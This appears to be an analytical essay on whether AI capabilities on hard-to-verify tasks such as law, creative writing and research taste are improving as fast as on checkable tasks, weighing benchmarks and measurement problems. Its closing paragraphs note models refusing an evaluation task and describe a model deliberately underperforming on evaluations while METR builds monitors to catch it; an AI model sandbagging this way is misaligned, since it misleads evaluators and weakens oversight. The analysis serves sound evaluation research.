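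Todd argues that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI not improving quickly at it. He thinks verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on harder-to-check tasks but take longer. He also expects skills learned on checkable tasks to carry over to others, although controlled studies of small models found that such transfer varies widely between domains. He accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, but he thinks four more years of current trends would probably produce AI that is superhuman at many hard-to-verify tasks.

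LMCA gives his estimate some support. If models match experts at judging arguments in the first half of 2028, that will be 14 to 19 months after METR found them matching skilled people on its coding tasks. The true delay would be longer, since they probably reached that level in coding before METR reported it. Two years is therefore a reasonable estimate for this one pair of abilities, provided the trend holds until 2028.

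Todd's example from law shows fast progress from a low level. On Harvey LAB, a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 could not complete any of the tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2, the best model, completed about 16% in November. Because the starting score was zero, there is no growth rate to extrapolate. Todd also reports that spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled during 2026, which suggests that lawyers find AI useful well before it can do whole assignments.

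His evidence on writing is harder to interpret. About 20% of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated, and they bring in about 10% of revenue, compared with almost none in 2023. If both shares refer to the same market, these books earn less than half as much on average as other books. AI also makes books much cheaper to produce, so their number could rise without any improvement in quality. Direct comparisons are better evidence. In side-by-side comparisons of creative writing by different models, the best models have improved steadily, apart from a brief decline with Claude Opus 4.8. In a New York Times quiz, readers preferred AI-generated text to that of famous authors more than half the time, though readers who like a passage might not find a whole novel worth reading.

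Todd's argument is weakest in his fastest scenario. He suggests that the gaps could close much sooner if someone discovered more efficient learning algorithms, and that AI might discover them in as little as a year because the task is probably verifiable. InnovationEval tests a small version of this task, and the best agent achieved 15% of one published method's gain. A year of fast progress could change that, but so far verifiability has not made the task easy.

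Ord's prediction is still difficult to test. None of the abilities in the table has visibly levelled off, which counts against a plateau at today's level, but an ability that will level off later can look just like one that is delayed. Suppose two abilities follow S-shaped curves that both double every 12 months in their early stages, but one eventually reaches a score of 100 and the other stops at 60. Early on, the lower curve looks the same as the higher one delayed by about nine months. The lower curve and the delayed one separate only as the lower one begins to flatten.

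The data don't clearly support a common rise either. TasteVal's two measures give doubling times of 3.0 and 14.6 months for the same models on the same tasks, so the estimated rate of progress depends on the measure even for one ability. METR's time horizon and LMCA scores are also in different units, so a doubling of one can't be compared directly with a ten-point gain on the other. Todd is right to argue in terms of the time until models reach the human level, which is a better common measure, but for most open-ended tasks nobody has enough data to estimate it. OpenAI's research tasks are a reason for caution, because models reached long horizons on METR's tasks well before they could reliably do comparable work inside a company.

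Strong performance on checkable work may also matter more in practice than the gaps suggest. METR found Claude Mythos 5.2 to be "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", mainly because of its performance in a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR (2026) still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain about this.

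### Why the profile does not reveal its cause

The abilities near the top of the table have automatic scores, and most of those near the bottom depend on people's judgement. InnovationEval and OpenAI's serving code are exceptions. RLVR could produce this pattern, but so could several other causes.

In an April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that after a one-off jump, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as earlier models on three of its four measures. Around the time of that jump, developers increased reinforcement learning, let models use more computation to answer, and had them write out their reasoning, so the timing can't show how much each change contributed.

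Epoch AI's fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, even though a program scores it. In this test, models write machine-learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that laboratories have not focused reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions. If so, their choice of training tasks mattered more here than whether a program could check the results. However, the data included only about a year from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real acceleration.

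Tasks also differ in how much pretraining data is available for them. The web contains an enormous amount of public code but very little of the private discussion in which researchers decide which projects to drop. Even without reinforcement learning, a model would probably be better at writing code than at choosing a research direction, and RLVR could widen or narrow that gap.

Measurement can distort both how capable a model appears and how fast it appears to improve. Suppose judges compare a model's work with an expert's, and the share of cases in which the model's is truly better rises from 50% to 80%. If the work is so hard to judge that they pick the wrong one a quarter of the time, the measured share rises only from 50% to 65%, half the true improvement. Open-ended abilities could therefore appear to improve slowly even if they were improving as fast as checkable ones.

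The human standard also differs between tests. METR compares models with the people who did its tasks, TasteVal uses the best of several specialists, and InnovationEval uses a successful published paper. InnovationEval might have shown a much smaller gap for the same models if Epoch AI had paid a few researchers to attempt the same problem from scratch and compared the agents with them.

A model can also score low because it refuses to do the work. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of TasteVal's eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data and found almost the same result when they scored every model on the other seven tasks. Counting the refusals as failures would have made both models look less capable than they are.

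Open refusals are easy to find, but a model could also deliberately do worse work than it is capable of without saying so. If it can complete 40% of a set of tasks but chooses to complete only 25%, an evaluator who sees only the score would underestimate its ability by more than a third.

The grades on METR's evaluation-design task can't show whether a model deliberately underperformed. METR warned in early 2026 that capable models may hold back on evaluations, and it has improved its automated monitors for catching this.
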